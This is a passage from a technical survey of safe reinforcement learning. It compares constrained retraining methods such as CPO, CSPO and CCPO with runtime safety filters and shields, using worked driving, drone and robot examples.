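Theory still gives a good reason to use the Lagrangian. For any fixed $\lambda$, the highest value of $L$ over all policies is at least as high as the best return within the budget, because the second term never lowers the score of a policy within budget. The $\lambda$ that minimizes this highest value gives the tightest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return within the budget. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

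The zero gap is surprising because it usually depends on concavity, and return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof avoids this difficulty by describing a policy through its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Expected return and expected cost are both averages over this measure, and any mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable, so the problem becomes linear.

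Suppose policy A has a return of 10 and a cost of 40, policy B has a return of 4 and a cost of 10, and the budget is 25. Some policy behaves on average like an even mixture of the two, with a return of 7 and a cost of exactly 25. If no policy does better than the mixtures of A and B, then 7 is the best return within the budget. At the matching multiplier of 0.2, A scores $10-0.2\times 15=7$ and B scores $4+0.2\times 15=7$. The bound therefore equals the best return, and the gap is zero.

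The same example shows why training may not settle on one policy. If $\lambda$ is slightly below 0.2, A has the highest score, and if it is slightly above, B does. A learner that found the best policy for each multiplier would therefore switch between A, which is 15 units over budget, and B, which is 15 units under. The multiplier would stay close to the right value and the cost would average 25 over many rounds, but the policy from any single round would be wrong. Real training takes small steps, which may soften the jumps, but nothing in the theorem rules them out. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the theorem to reject a lack of convexity as the explanation for difficulties in constrained learning. The difficulty in the example arises because A, B and every mixture of them score the same at the correct multiplier, but only some of these policies are within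 budget.

Paternain and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't provide a procedure, since finding the best policy for even one multiplier is a full reinforcement learning problem. In the abstract they claim convergence to "the optimal solution", but in the body of the paper they describe their algorithm's result as a "locally optimal, feasible solution". The second claim is weaker, because a locally optimal policy could be the one that makes the car crawl over the hill.

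They also show that using a neural network loses little in principle. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, it can match that policy's occupation measure to within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For a discount factor of 0.99 that is $100\epsilon$, so the network has to be quite accurate to keep the loss small on long-horizon tasks.

Two kinds of safety requirement fall outside the theorem. One is a hard constraint, which has a budget of zero. If costs are never negative, no policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. The other is a constraint that must hold under every plausible model of the environment, for example across a range of friction values. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is positive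 when a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Constrained policy optimisation

In 2017 the main alternative to adjusting a multiplier was to limit how far each update could go. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to stay close to the constraint, and not only the final one. Their method, CPO, uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict what a slightly different policy would earn and cost. The prediction relies on advantages. The reward advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with the current policy's average choice there, and the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra cost. Each update solves

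$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}\le \xi,\quad \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The states come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies, and the policies within distance $\delta$ form the trust region. The predictions may be too inaccurate to use outside this region.

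Like the minimal-deviation requirement in repair, the trust region limits how far the policy can move, but it limits the distance from the latest policy rather than from the original. After a few hundred updates, the policy can be far from the original.

Achiam and colleagues prove that one update can exceed the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where it is largest. The bound is loose. Belouadah and colleagues later ran CPO with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, for which it comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If there is one state in which the new policy's choice adds a single expected unit of cost, the bound permits an excess of 1,400 over a budget of 25. In practice CPO does far better than that, but the theorem can't be the reason to trust it with a real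 car. The algorithm that people actually run also replaces the exact update with a local approximation.

Achiam and colleagues present constrained policy optimization (CPO) as keeping policies close to satisfying the constraint throughout training, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it among algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. Both descriptions are defensible, because a policy that stays close to satisfying the constraint can still violate it during training.

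An owner who discovers a violation starts retraining at a disadvantage, because the current policy already exceeds the safety limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) ignores reward for that update and changes the policy only to reduce the violation.

### The shortest way back to the budget

CSPO, the 2026 method of Belouadah and colleagues, deals with this situation without ignoring reward. Let $g(\theta)$ be the amount by which a policy with weights $\theta$ exceeds its budget, and let $\nabla g$ be the gradient, the direction in which the excess grows fastest. If the excess changes roughly linearly nearby, the smallest change in the weights that removes it is

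$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g(\theta)}{\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2}\,\nabla g(\theta),$$

and its length is $g/\|\nabla g\|$. With an excess of 10 and a gradient of size 5, the budget is 2 units away in the space of weights. With a gradient of size 50 it is only 0.2 units away, and a step of 2 would overshoot badly. Ordinary primal-dual training takes no account of this difference.

CSPO doesn't take the whole step at once, since the gradient is an estimate from a limited sample. It adds a penalty to the training objective that pulls the policy a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the way back. The effect is to replace the multiplier $\lambda$ with

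$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\, g(\theta)}{\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2}$$

while the policy is over budget. The extra term responds immediately to a violation and disappears as soon as the violation does, so $\lambda$ no longer has to build up over several rounds. Because the term is zero for every policy within budget, it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

CSPO's correction is minimal in the same mathematical sense as some repairs, but it minimises the change in weights, and the walking-aid experiments showed that a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. CSPO also continues training for reward after the correction, so nothing keeps the policy close to its old behaviour.

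Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks. Five tasks reward a robot for moving forward and assign a cost to excessive speed. The other four are navigation tasks, which reward it for reaching goals and assign a cost to entering unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25 in every task. In PointGoal, a navigation task, CSPO achieved a return of 23.8 at an average cost of 23.7. PPO-Lag achieved 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, while CPO achieved 22.6 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 26.9. CSPO also had the highest return among methods within the limit in the other three navigation tasks.

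CSPO did less well in HalfCheetah, a running task, where it earned 2,008. At least four other methods earned more while staying within budget, and the best of them earned 2,871. This contradicts the paper's statement that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns in the movement tasks.

CSPO usually recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lag. After exceeding the budget in PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 epochs to get back within it, against 7.1 for PPO-Lag, and kept almost all of its reward while doing so. In Ant, another movement task, the figures were 5.2 and 14.0. But in PointButton, CSPO violated the budget more often, an average of 104 times per training run against 83 for PPO-Lag. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so even a three-epoch recovery means 60,000 steps with an over-budget policy, which is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a public road.

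Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that their correction depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when costs are sparse. An owner whose policy fails rarely but badly will have this problem, because most training batches will contain no failures.

### Improving reward and safety in the same step

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, start from that problem. They object that expected cost says little about whether the present state is leading towards a violation, and that it becomes a weaker training signal as violations become rare. Their method, CCPO, trains a second network to estimate the risk of each state under the current policy. The risk $F$ satisfies

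$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,\big(1-s(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $s(x)$, between 0 and 1, measures how badly state $x$ violates the constraints now. In the simplest version $s$ is 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise. If the car will leave the road in exactly $N$ steps, its risk is then $\gamma^N$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 0.90 at ten steps from the edge and 0.37 at 100 steps. The risk is exactly zero if the policy will stay safe forever, so the zero-risk states are the policy's feasible set $X^\pi$.

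Each update is meant to increase reward and reduce risk, and each goal has its own direction in weight space. When the two directions conflict, adding them can cancel the progress on one goal. CCPO removes from each direction the part that works against the other before adding the two.

In two dimensions, let the reward direction be $(1,0)$ and the risk-reducing direction $(-1,1)$. Their sum, $(0,1)$, reduces risk but does not increase reward. Removing from each direction the part that opposes the other gives $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. Any sum of these two with positive weights both increases reward and reduces risk, and all such sums form the cone in the paper's title. CCPO's weights would give about $(0.29,0.71)$.

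Hao and colleagues prove that when the return and risk gradients conflict, each update still increases return and reduces average risk, as long as the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. In practice the gradients are estimates, so the proof explains the design but doesn't guarantee how the trained policy will behave. When the return-increasing and risk-reducing directions are almost exactly opposed, removing the conflicting part leaves almost nothing, and CCPO follows only the risk-reducing direction.

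Their first test is almost the same as the car approaching an obstacle. The policy controls the brakes and has to stop in time without braking more than necessary. Cost combines braking effort with speed. From 15 starting positions, CCPO always stopped in time, with an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its cost was 39.4% above the optimum. Three other methods, including PPO-Lag, failed from at least one position. Retraining with the constraint included from the beginning makes it possible to find the best safe policy, but CPO's result shows that it can also produce a safe policy that is far from the best.

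They then used four simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives the episode violation rate and the average return over the last tenth of training. FRI is an earlier method that also learns which states are feasible.

| | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
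| PPO-Lag | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO and PPO-Lag in every task, and it gave up little or no return in the first three. In RacecarGoal, its return was lower than CPO's. CPO and PPO-Lag may have violation rates near 50% because they are trained to meet the budget on average. If an episode counts as a violation when its own cost exceeds the budget, a policy whose average cost equals the budget will fail in roughly half of its episodes.

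The risk signal weakens as a violation becomes more severe, and Hao and colleagues note that this makes it better for avoiding violations than for recovering from them. For example, it can teach the car to slow down before it reaches ice, but is less useful for teaching it to recover after it has left the road.

### What retraining needs and what it leaves open

Retraining needs a great deal of experience as well as a reward function. Belouadah and colleagues used ten million steps per training run, which would take more than 11 days of continuous driving at ten decisions a second. Most owners would have to use a simulator, so the new policy's safety would depend on how accurate the simulator is.

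*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that trains on the real system instead. The algorithm samples several plausible models of the environment and accepts only policies that stay within the safety budget in all of them. As data accumulates, the models become more alike, and the algorithm can accept faster or less cautious policies. But it has to start with a rough model whose error has a known limit, and with at least one policy that stays within budget, with some margin, under every model within that limit. An owner whose only policy has just failed may not have a policy that meets this requirement.

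The most serious objection is that these methods mostly limit average cost, and a low average can still include a severe crash. Supporters of retraining can reply that the problem is the choice of constraint. An owner who can't accept a single failure should train against a state-wise constraint, which applies to each state on each trajectory, and CCPO's risk signal is a step toward one. The simplest version of that signal also limits the chance of failure. If the average risk over starting states is 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the probability of a violation within 100 steps is at most $0.001/0.99^{100}$, or about 0.27%.

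The reply is good as far as the training objective goes, but the results are less complete. CCPO still had violation rates between 0.3% and 4.9%, and the network that estimates its risk can be wrong. Some claims of zero violation are also weaker than they seem. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the constraint slightly during optimisation so that learning errors don't push the policy over the real limit. But its proof measures violation as an average over the occupation measure, so a policy could have zero violation in this sense and still crash on some trips.

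Supporters also answer the charge that retraining breaks behaviour that used to work by pointing out that the reinforcement learning in Guan and Li's comparison used only the scenarios that had failed. Training on the full range of scenarios would at least reward the policy for behaviour that already worked.

### Starting again or starting from the old policy

Retraining can begin from random weights or from the old policy, and the argument about old habits applies fully only when it begins from random weights. Majd and colleagues started both of their reinforcement learning baselines from the old policy, while Belouadah and colleagues started from new networks. Neither group tried both starting points under the same constraint, nor did Hao and colleagues, so their experiments can't show which is better.

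In theory, an old policy's preferences can weaken the training signal for a safe alternative. The car in the earlier example was left with a slow route worth 1 point and a safe detour worth 9. Its old preferences give the detour a probability of only 2%, for an average of 1.16 points. With the usual method of turning a network's scores into probabilities, the training signal for the detour is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average. That is $0.02\times(9-1.16)$, or about 0.16, from the old policy. Starting from equal probabilities, it is $0.5\times(9-5)=2$, about 13 times as strong. An old policy that never took the detour would produce no signal for it, so training would have to add some random exploration to discover it.

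But a new network has to learn from scratch how to stay in its lane, brake smoothly and do everything else the old policy already did well. Starting from the old policy is therefore likely to be faster when the best safe policy is close to it, but more likely to get stuck when it is not. The owner usually doesn't know which case applies before training. Trying both approaches and comparing their returns within the budget would help to settle this, but it requires a second training run.

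## The case for leaving the policy alone and correcting its actions

An owner who bought a policy from a supplier may have neither the weights needed to repair it nor the reward function needed to retrain it. A safety filter can still work, even if nobody understands the network, because all it needs from the policy is the proposed action at each step.

Advocates of filters also point out that a filter checks every action, whereas the usual retraining methods limit only the average cost. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a safety theorem that holds for any filtered policy, even a bad one. If the safety requirement changes, the owner can recompute the filter and keep the policy. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often takes far less computation than retraining.

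### One decision of a safety filter

A typical filter has three parts, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes as a monitor that measures the risk, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes over. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how these parts work together in an established design called model predictive shielding (MPS):

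1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the environment to predict the next state.
3. From that state, it simulates the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the simulation reaches a safe resting state, the filter passes the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the fallback's action.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s on ice, towards an obstacle it cannot steer round. The fallback is to brake at 1 m/s², which stops the car in 50 metres. With 65 metres left, the policy proposes to hold its speed for a second. That would leave 55 metres, so the filter passes the action. With 55 metres left, the same action would leave only 45, so the filter brakes instead. After a second of braking, the car is moving at 9 m/s with 45.5 metres left and needs 40.5 to stop.

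The filter keeps the car safe by never letting it enter a state from which braking would fail, so the car can still brake safely whatever the policy proposes next. This argument depends on a safe starting state and a correct model, but not on how the policy behaves.

The filter keeps the system inside the feasible set of the fallback policy, which may be much smaller than the largest feasible set, $X^*$. If the fallback can only brake, the filter will stop the car in front of obstacles it could have steered around.

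### What each kind of filter requires

| | Knowledge of the environment | Check at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | A finite graph of states, showing where each action can lead | Look up which actions are safe |
| Predictive filter | A model to simulate, a limit on its error, and a set of states that a known controller can keep safe | Search for a safe sequence of later actions |
| Barrier-function filter | Equations of motion, and a suitable barrier function | Test an inequality, and find the nearest action that satisfies it |

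The designer of a discrete shield works out the safe actions in advance. To do this, Anand and colleagues need only the structure of the graph, not probabilities or rewards. But the graph has to include everything that could happen, and Goodall and Belardinelli consider the classical method practical only for known environments or simple safety rules.

A predictive filter does more of its computation while the system runs. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses one that plans a sequence of actions ending in the known safe set. The whole plan must satisfy the constraints for every model error within an assumed limit. The filter carries out the first action and then plans again. It needs a trustworthy limit on the model's error, but not a map of all the safe states.

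A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive in safe states, the opposite sign convention to Lv and colleagues' certificates. The filter limits how fast $h$ can fall as it approaches zero. For the car, let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the obstacle, and let the speed $v$ be at most $kd$ for some constant $k$. The driver controls acceleration $u$ and not speed, so the filter applies the same idea a second time, to the margin $kd-v$. The result is

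$$u\le k^2d-2kv.$$

With $k=0.1$ per second, a car travelling at 5 m/s may hold its speed at 100 metres from the obstacle but must brake at 0.5 m/s² at 50 metres. At 15 m/s and 150 metres, the formula requires braking at 1.5 m/s², which is impossible on ice. The car could still stop in 112.5 metres by braking as hard as the ice allows, but no available action satisfies the filter's condition. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list this as a weakness of barrier functions, which don't guarantee that the machine can perform the required action. Finding a good barrier function is also difficult.

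All three kinds of filter need a model. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, can learn what it needs from experience. It trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At step $t$, the filter passes an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit $\epsilon_t$. These limits add up to at most $\epsilon$, so if the starting states are safe enough and the risk estimates are correct, the probability of any violation is at most $\epsilon$. This is a chance constraint, so it still allows some violations.

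In RECREG's exact mode, the owner supplies the transition probabilities. The other modes either estimate these probabilities by counting outcomes or learn the risk of each action directly. The theorem for the counting mode shows how much data a strong guarantee can require. Splitting a 1% limit evenly over 100 steps allows each step a risk of 0.0001. If the effects of an unsafe action appear within 20 steps, the required number of visits to each state-action pair, including the dangerous ones, is $(20/0.0001)^2$, or 40 billion, multiplied by the number of states, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

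RECREG did much better in tests than this theorem suggests. In small environments such as grid worlds, it met the required safety probability in almost every case, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a neural-network version on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. No single image shows how long a diver has been on board, so the model had to track it across frames. The neural-network version had a low violation rate and higher returns than the baselines, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

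### Recomputing a shield for a new requirement

Anand and colleagues' shields, called STARs, can change while the system runs. In each state, the shield conditions the policy on safe actions, which gives the policy $\bar\pi$ from the discussion of repair. Conditioning fails if the policy gives an unsafe action probability 1, so Anand and colleagues suggest first adding a small amount to the probability of every action. Unless another rule applies, the shield then chooses among the safe actions at random in such states, which may be a poor way to drive.

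These shields can also enforce progress towards a goal, such as a robot returning repeatedly to its charging station. Each time the policy passes up an action that leads towards the goal, the shield makes that action more likely. Suppose the action's original probability is 0.05 and each missed chance adds 0.1 to its weight. After five misses its weight is 0.55, against 0.95 for the alternatives, so its probability rises to about 37%. The owner can increase the added amount when the goal is urgent and reduce it when ordinary reward matters more.

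To add a new goal, the shield combines the rules for that goal with the existing ones. If a motor fails, the shield marks the actions that need it as unsafe. The guarantee continues only if the system can still meet all the requirements when the change takes effect; a new rule about an obstacle, for example, won't help a car that is already too close to stop.

Anand and colleagues tested the STARs filter on a simulated lunar lander. They trained a policy to land safely anywhere. Then, without changing its weights, they required it to land on a randomly placed pad, which it had never trained to do. Over 200 runs, the original policy landed on the pad 10.5% of the time. A shield that only blocked unsafe actions raised this to 31%, and STARs raised it to 87%.

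This result came from a very crude model. The lander's state has eight dimensions, but the shield used only its position on a 60-by-60 grid and assumed that each action moved the lander by one square. Anand and colleagues therefore do not claim a proof for the lander. The test shows that a filter can be useful even with a poor model, but an owner who needs a hard constraint would need a much better model.

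### Why filtered policies jerk and stall

The main objection to filters is that they can cause what engineers call chattering when the policy doesn't take them into account. Suppose a policy would steer a car across the lane marking to cut a corner, and the filter steers it back. At the next step the car is away from the marking, so the policy's action is safe again and the filter allows it. The policy then steers towards the marking again, and the car weaves along the edge of its lane as the cycle repeats.

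Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) points out that engineers may have measured the model's error without testing such rapid changes in the controls. The real error during chattering can then exceed the limit the filter assumes.

*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) reports severe problems of this kind on a real humanoid robot. The robot had to follow a reaching movement whose path went through a basketball, while a barrier-function filter kept its hand away from the ball. With a policy trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of the ten trials. It also violated the constraint 47% of the time, even with the filter on. This filter relaxes its constraints when it cannot satisfy them all, and the paper claims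 no unconditional guarantee for it.

A simple example illustrates part of the problem. Suppose a ball is slightly to the left of the hand's path in one case and slightly to the right in another, with everything else the same. A policy that has no information about the ball will propose the same movement both times, although moving left is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. The filter can correct the movement when the hand gets close, but by then the rest of the body is already carrying out the original plan.

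### Training with the filter in place

One solution is to train the policy together with its filter, so that it learns to work within the limits. Oh and colleagues prove that, with the right kind of filter, this need not rule out the best safe policy.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues modified ordinary training by filtering the actions, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each correction, and starting every episode in a state that the filter could keep safe. The penalty is $\alpha\|u-u'\|^2$, where $u$ is the proposed action and $u'$ the corrected one. Without it, a slightly unsafe proposal has the same effect on training as a very unsafe one if both lead to the same corrected action.

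Their test used a simulated drone flying a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a perfect flight would have violated the constraint. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness of controls, with filter | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
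| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter and $\alpha=1$ increased the return by 7% and more than halved the jerkiness compared with ordinary training. But a simple penalty for violations, with no filter in training, achieved almost as much. The returns were 214.1 with the filter and 210.3 with the penalty, a small difference given the standard deviation of about 14. The filter's clearest benefit was during training, when it cut the share of unsafe steps from at least 67% to 0.22%, which would matter a lot to an owner who has to train on a real drone.

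Mohnot and colleagues started from trained policies, as an owner with a faulty policy would. Their method, CoFiT, fine-tunes the policy with the filter on. It also gives the policy information about where the nearest constraint is, which actions would make matters worse and how the filter has recently corrected it. On the real robot, no trial needed an operator stop after this training, and the share of time spent violating constraints fell from 47% to 8%. For a second base policy, which had needed no stops before, that share fell only from 7.6% to 5.2%, and the error in following the movement rose from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres.

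In simulation, much of the improvement came from the information about constraints. Fine-tuning the first policy with only the filter left it violating constraints 19.3% of the time. Adding the information reduced this to 5.0% without any change to the reward, and adding penalties for corrections reduced it to 1.7%.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, use corrections only as a training signal, so that the final policy can run without a filter. For each proposed action $a$, their method samples a few small changes $\Delta a$ and picks the one that minimises

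$$\lambda_s\|\Delta a\|_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a+\Delta a)-\xi\big).$$

Here $Q_C$ is the estimated total cost after the action, $\xi$ is the cost budget and $\lambda_s$ sets the penalty for large changes. Training then pushes the policy towards the corrected action, aiming to make the average correction zero. The weight on this aim grows while corrections continue and doesn't fall when they stop. If the policy drifts back over the budget, the full weight applies at once, unlike in ordinary Lagrangian training. The corrections never replace an action that the system carries out, so SGPC is a retraining method that borrows the idea of a filter.

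In eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, one version of SGPC kept its average cost at 14.4 or below. In a walking task it earned a reward of 2,831 at a cost of 1.5, while the best of five other methods earned 2,680 at a cost of 14.1. In a button-pressing task it earned 29.4, less than any of the other five methods. Its average cost there was 14.4 with a standard deviation of 19.6, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit. A correction of zero is weak evidence that an action is safe, because it can also mean that none of the few sampled changes was enough of an improvement.

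All of these methods change the policy, so they aren't an option for an owner who chose a filter because the weights or the reward function were unavailable.

### Planning a better override

Banerjee and colleagues improve the override instead. In ordinary MPS, the fallback policy accounts only for safety, so it may stop a robot in front of an obstacle that the robot could go around. They call this lost reward recovery regret. In a state where the filter intervenes, it is the best available return minus the return from taking one fallback action and then acting optimally. It is zero in other states, and the total is averaged over all the states that the system visits.

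Their method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), searches for a short sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The ordinary fallback must still be able to make the system safe from every state in the sequence. The function $Q$, which the policy learns in training, estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan. DMPS carries out the plan's first action and then checks the policy's next proposal as usual. If it finds no plan, it uses the ordinary fallback, so the safety argument is the same as for MPS.

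Banerjee and colleagues prove that with enough search, recovery regret shrinks at least in proportion to $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the length of the plan. They used $n=5$ in their experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^5$ is still 0.95, so the theorem gives little reason to expect good results from such a short plan. The quality of $Q$ probably matters more.

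DMPS was tested on 13 benchmarks, five with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles. In the eight with moving obstacles, its shield intervened an average of 21.3 times per episode, 76% fewer than the 90.4 for MPS, the next best method on this measure. (These averages come from the paper's results for each benchmark. Its text gives 24.7 and 124.1, a reduction of 80%.) The reduction varied by benchmark, from 27% in one to over 90% in another.

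The hardest benchmark had two rotating walls around the goal, each with a small gap. In one version, model predictive shielding (MPS) pushed the robot back whenever it approached the first gap, and most runs never got through. Its average return was −0.9, against 13.0 for dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS). In many of the benchmarks, MPS intervened more often with further training, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and kept running into the same obstacle.

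CPO and PPO-Lag, the retraining methods from the previous section, have no shield, so Banerjee and colleagues counted their safety violations instead. With moving obstacles, CPO averaged between 1.7 and 12.1 violations per episode and PPO-Lag between 2.9 and 11.8, and neither achieved a positive average return in any of the eight benchmarks. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that harsh penalties led both methods to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. In three of the five benchmarks with fixed obstacles, both methods had no violations and earned about as much as DMPS.

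This comparison favours DMPS because it had a perfect model of each environment, which CPO and PPO-Lag lacked. DMPS also trained its policies with the shield on, and the policies learned from the planner's actions. An owner could add the planner to a finished policy, but Banerjee and colleagues don't report how well that works. The planner would also need the reward function and an estimate of long-term reward, which the supplier of a black-box policy may not provide.

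### When the filter is missing or wrong

A filter leaves the flaw in the policy. If someone later copies the policy into another car without the filter, that car will slide out of its lane on ice as before. Training with a filter can make this worse, because the policy may come to rely on the corrections. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that such training always carries a risk of dependence. In the drone experiment, the policy trained with $\alpha=1$ had a return of 214.1 with its filter and 31.2 without it. With $\alpha=10$, removing the filter didn't lower the return, but the policy still violated the constraints without it, as did every other policy in the comparison.

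A small error in the filter's model can void the safety guarantee. Suppose the filter assumes that the car can brake at 1 m/s² on ice, but it can only brake at 0.9 m/s². The filter may let a car travelling at 10 m/s wait until it is 50 metres from an obstacle before braking. The car then needs 55.6 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s.

An engineer can guard against this by assuming a larger error, but the filter then intervenes earlier and more often. On a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors as large as 0.127. Because there were many outliers, they set the filter's limit at 0.052, three standard deviations above the average, so the proof doesn't cover the largest errors they measured.

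## How much reward a safety constraint must cost

Repair, retraining and filtering can each lower a policy's return. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the constraint may rule out the policies that earn the most, and then even a perfect method has to give up some reward. Let $J^*$ be the best return without the constraint, $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ the best return of any policy that satisfies it, and $J(\pi')$ the return of the safe policy that the owner ends up with. The total loss has two parts:

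$$J^*-J(\pi')=\underbrace{\big(J^*-J^*_{\text{safe}}\big)}_{\text{price of the constraint}}+\underbrace{\big(J^*_{\text{safe}}-J(\pi')\big)}_{\text{excess loss}}.$$

The gap in reward between the best unconstrained policy and the best safe policy depends only on the task and the safety requirement, so no method can avoid it. Any further loss depends on the method and can be zero. Many claims about a trade-off between safety and performance concern only one of these two losses.

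An owner usually sees neither number directly. They see only the drop from the old policy's return, which may have been below $J^*$. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired earned more after the repair than before. This shows that the original controllers were far from optimal, but banning collisions could still lower the highest achievable return in that task.

### Two roads to the same goal

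Suppose a car starts at S and each move lowers its reward by one point. The short road goes from S to A, then through a hazard H to the goal. At A the car can take a detour around H, which needs six more moves. A separate road leads from S to the goal in five moves.

| Route | Return | Passes through H |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, H, goal | −3 | Yes |
| Separate road from S | −5 | No |
| S, A, then the detour | −7 | No |

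The best return is −3 without a constraint and −5 if the car must never enter H, so the constraint lowers the best return by 2. A policy that still drives to A and then takes the detour earns −7, an excess loss of 2 relative to the best policy that avoids H.

Several methods would produce that policy. Driving from S to A is safe because the detour is still available. The first unsafe action is the move from A into H, so a filter lets the car go to A and then blocks that move. ReachECO, which works backwards from a failure, would find the detour at A and stop there. Conditioning each decision on safe actions, the closest repair for a single decision, also does not change the choice at S.

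The size of a repair doesn't show which repair is better. Changing one action, at either A or S, makes the trip safe, so both repairs change the same number of states. The worse repair, at A, even has the lower expected disagreement. The policy repaired at A differs from the original on one move in seven (14%), compared with one in five (20%) for the policy repaired at S.

After the repair at S, the policy would still drive into H if a trip began at A. To make the policy safe from every recoverable state, the owner has to change the actions at both S and A, which leaves the return from S at −5.

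When the filter is added also matters. Adding it to the finished policy gives a reward of −7. If the car trains with the filter in place, it learns that going to A leads to a seven-move trip, so it switches to the separate road and earns −5. The 2-point difference is entirely excess loss, because the filter and the unavoidable loss are the same in both cases.

### What a little permitted risk is worth

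Suppose the owner lets the car pass through H on up to 10% of trips. The best policy takes the short road 10% of the time and the separate road otherwise, and earns

$$0.1\times(-3)+0.9\times(-5)=-4.8.$$

The car makes this random choice at S. A policy that always went to A and chose at random there would also meet the limit but earn only −6.6.

Each extra percentage point of permitted risk saves 0.02 moves per trip, or 2 moves per unit of probability. This rate is the multiplier $\lambda$ from the Lagrangian method, which is the reward gained per unit of permitted risk when the limit is loosened slightly.

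In this example the multiplier happens to equal the reward lost to the hard constraint, but the two can be very different. Suppose that driving through H causes a crash only once in 100 trips, and that the constraint limits crashes. Ruling out crashes entirely still takes two extra moves. But the short road now adds only 0.01 to the probability of a crash, so for limits below 1% the multiplier is $2/0.01=200$. Even a fixed penalty of 100 per crash would be too small to make the car safe. The trained car would still take the short road, because $-3-0.01\times 100=-4$ is better than −5.

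With the original hazard and the 10% limit, no fixed penalty identifies the best policy, because at the correct multiplier of 2 both roads and every mixture of them score the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this happens in general. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained problem may require them, so merging reward and cost into one number can't be enough to solve it.

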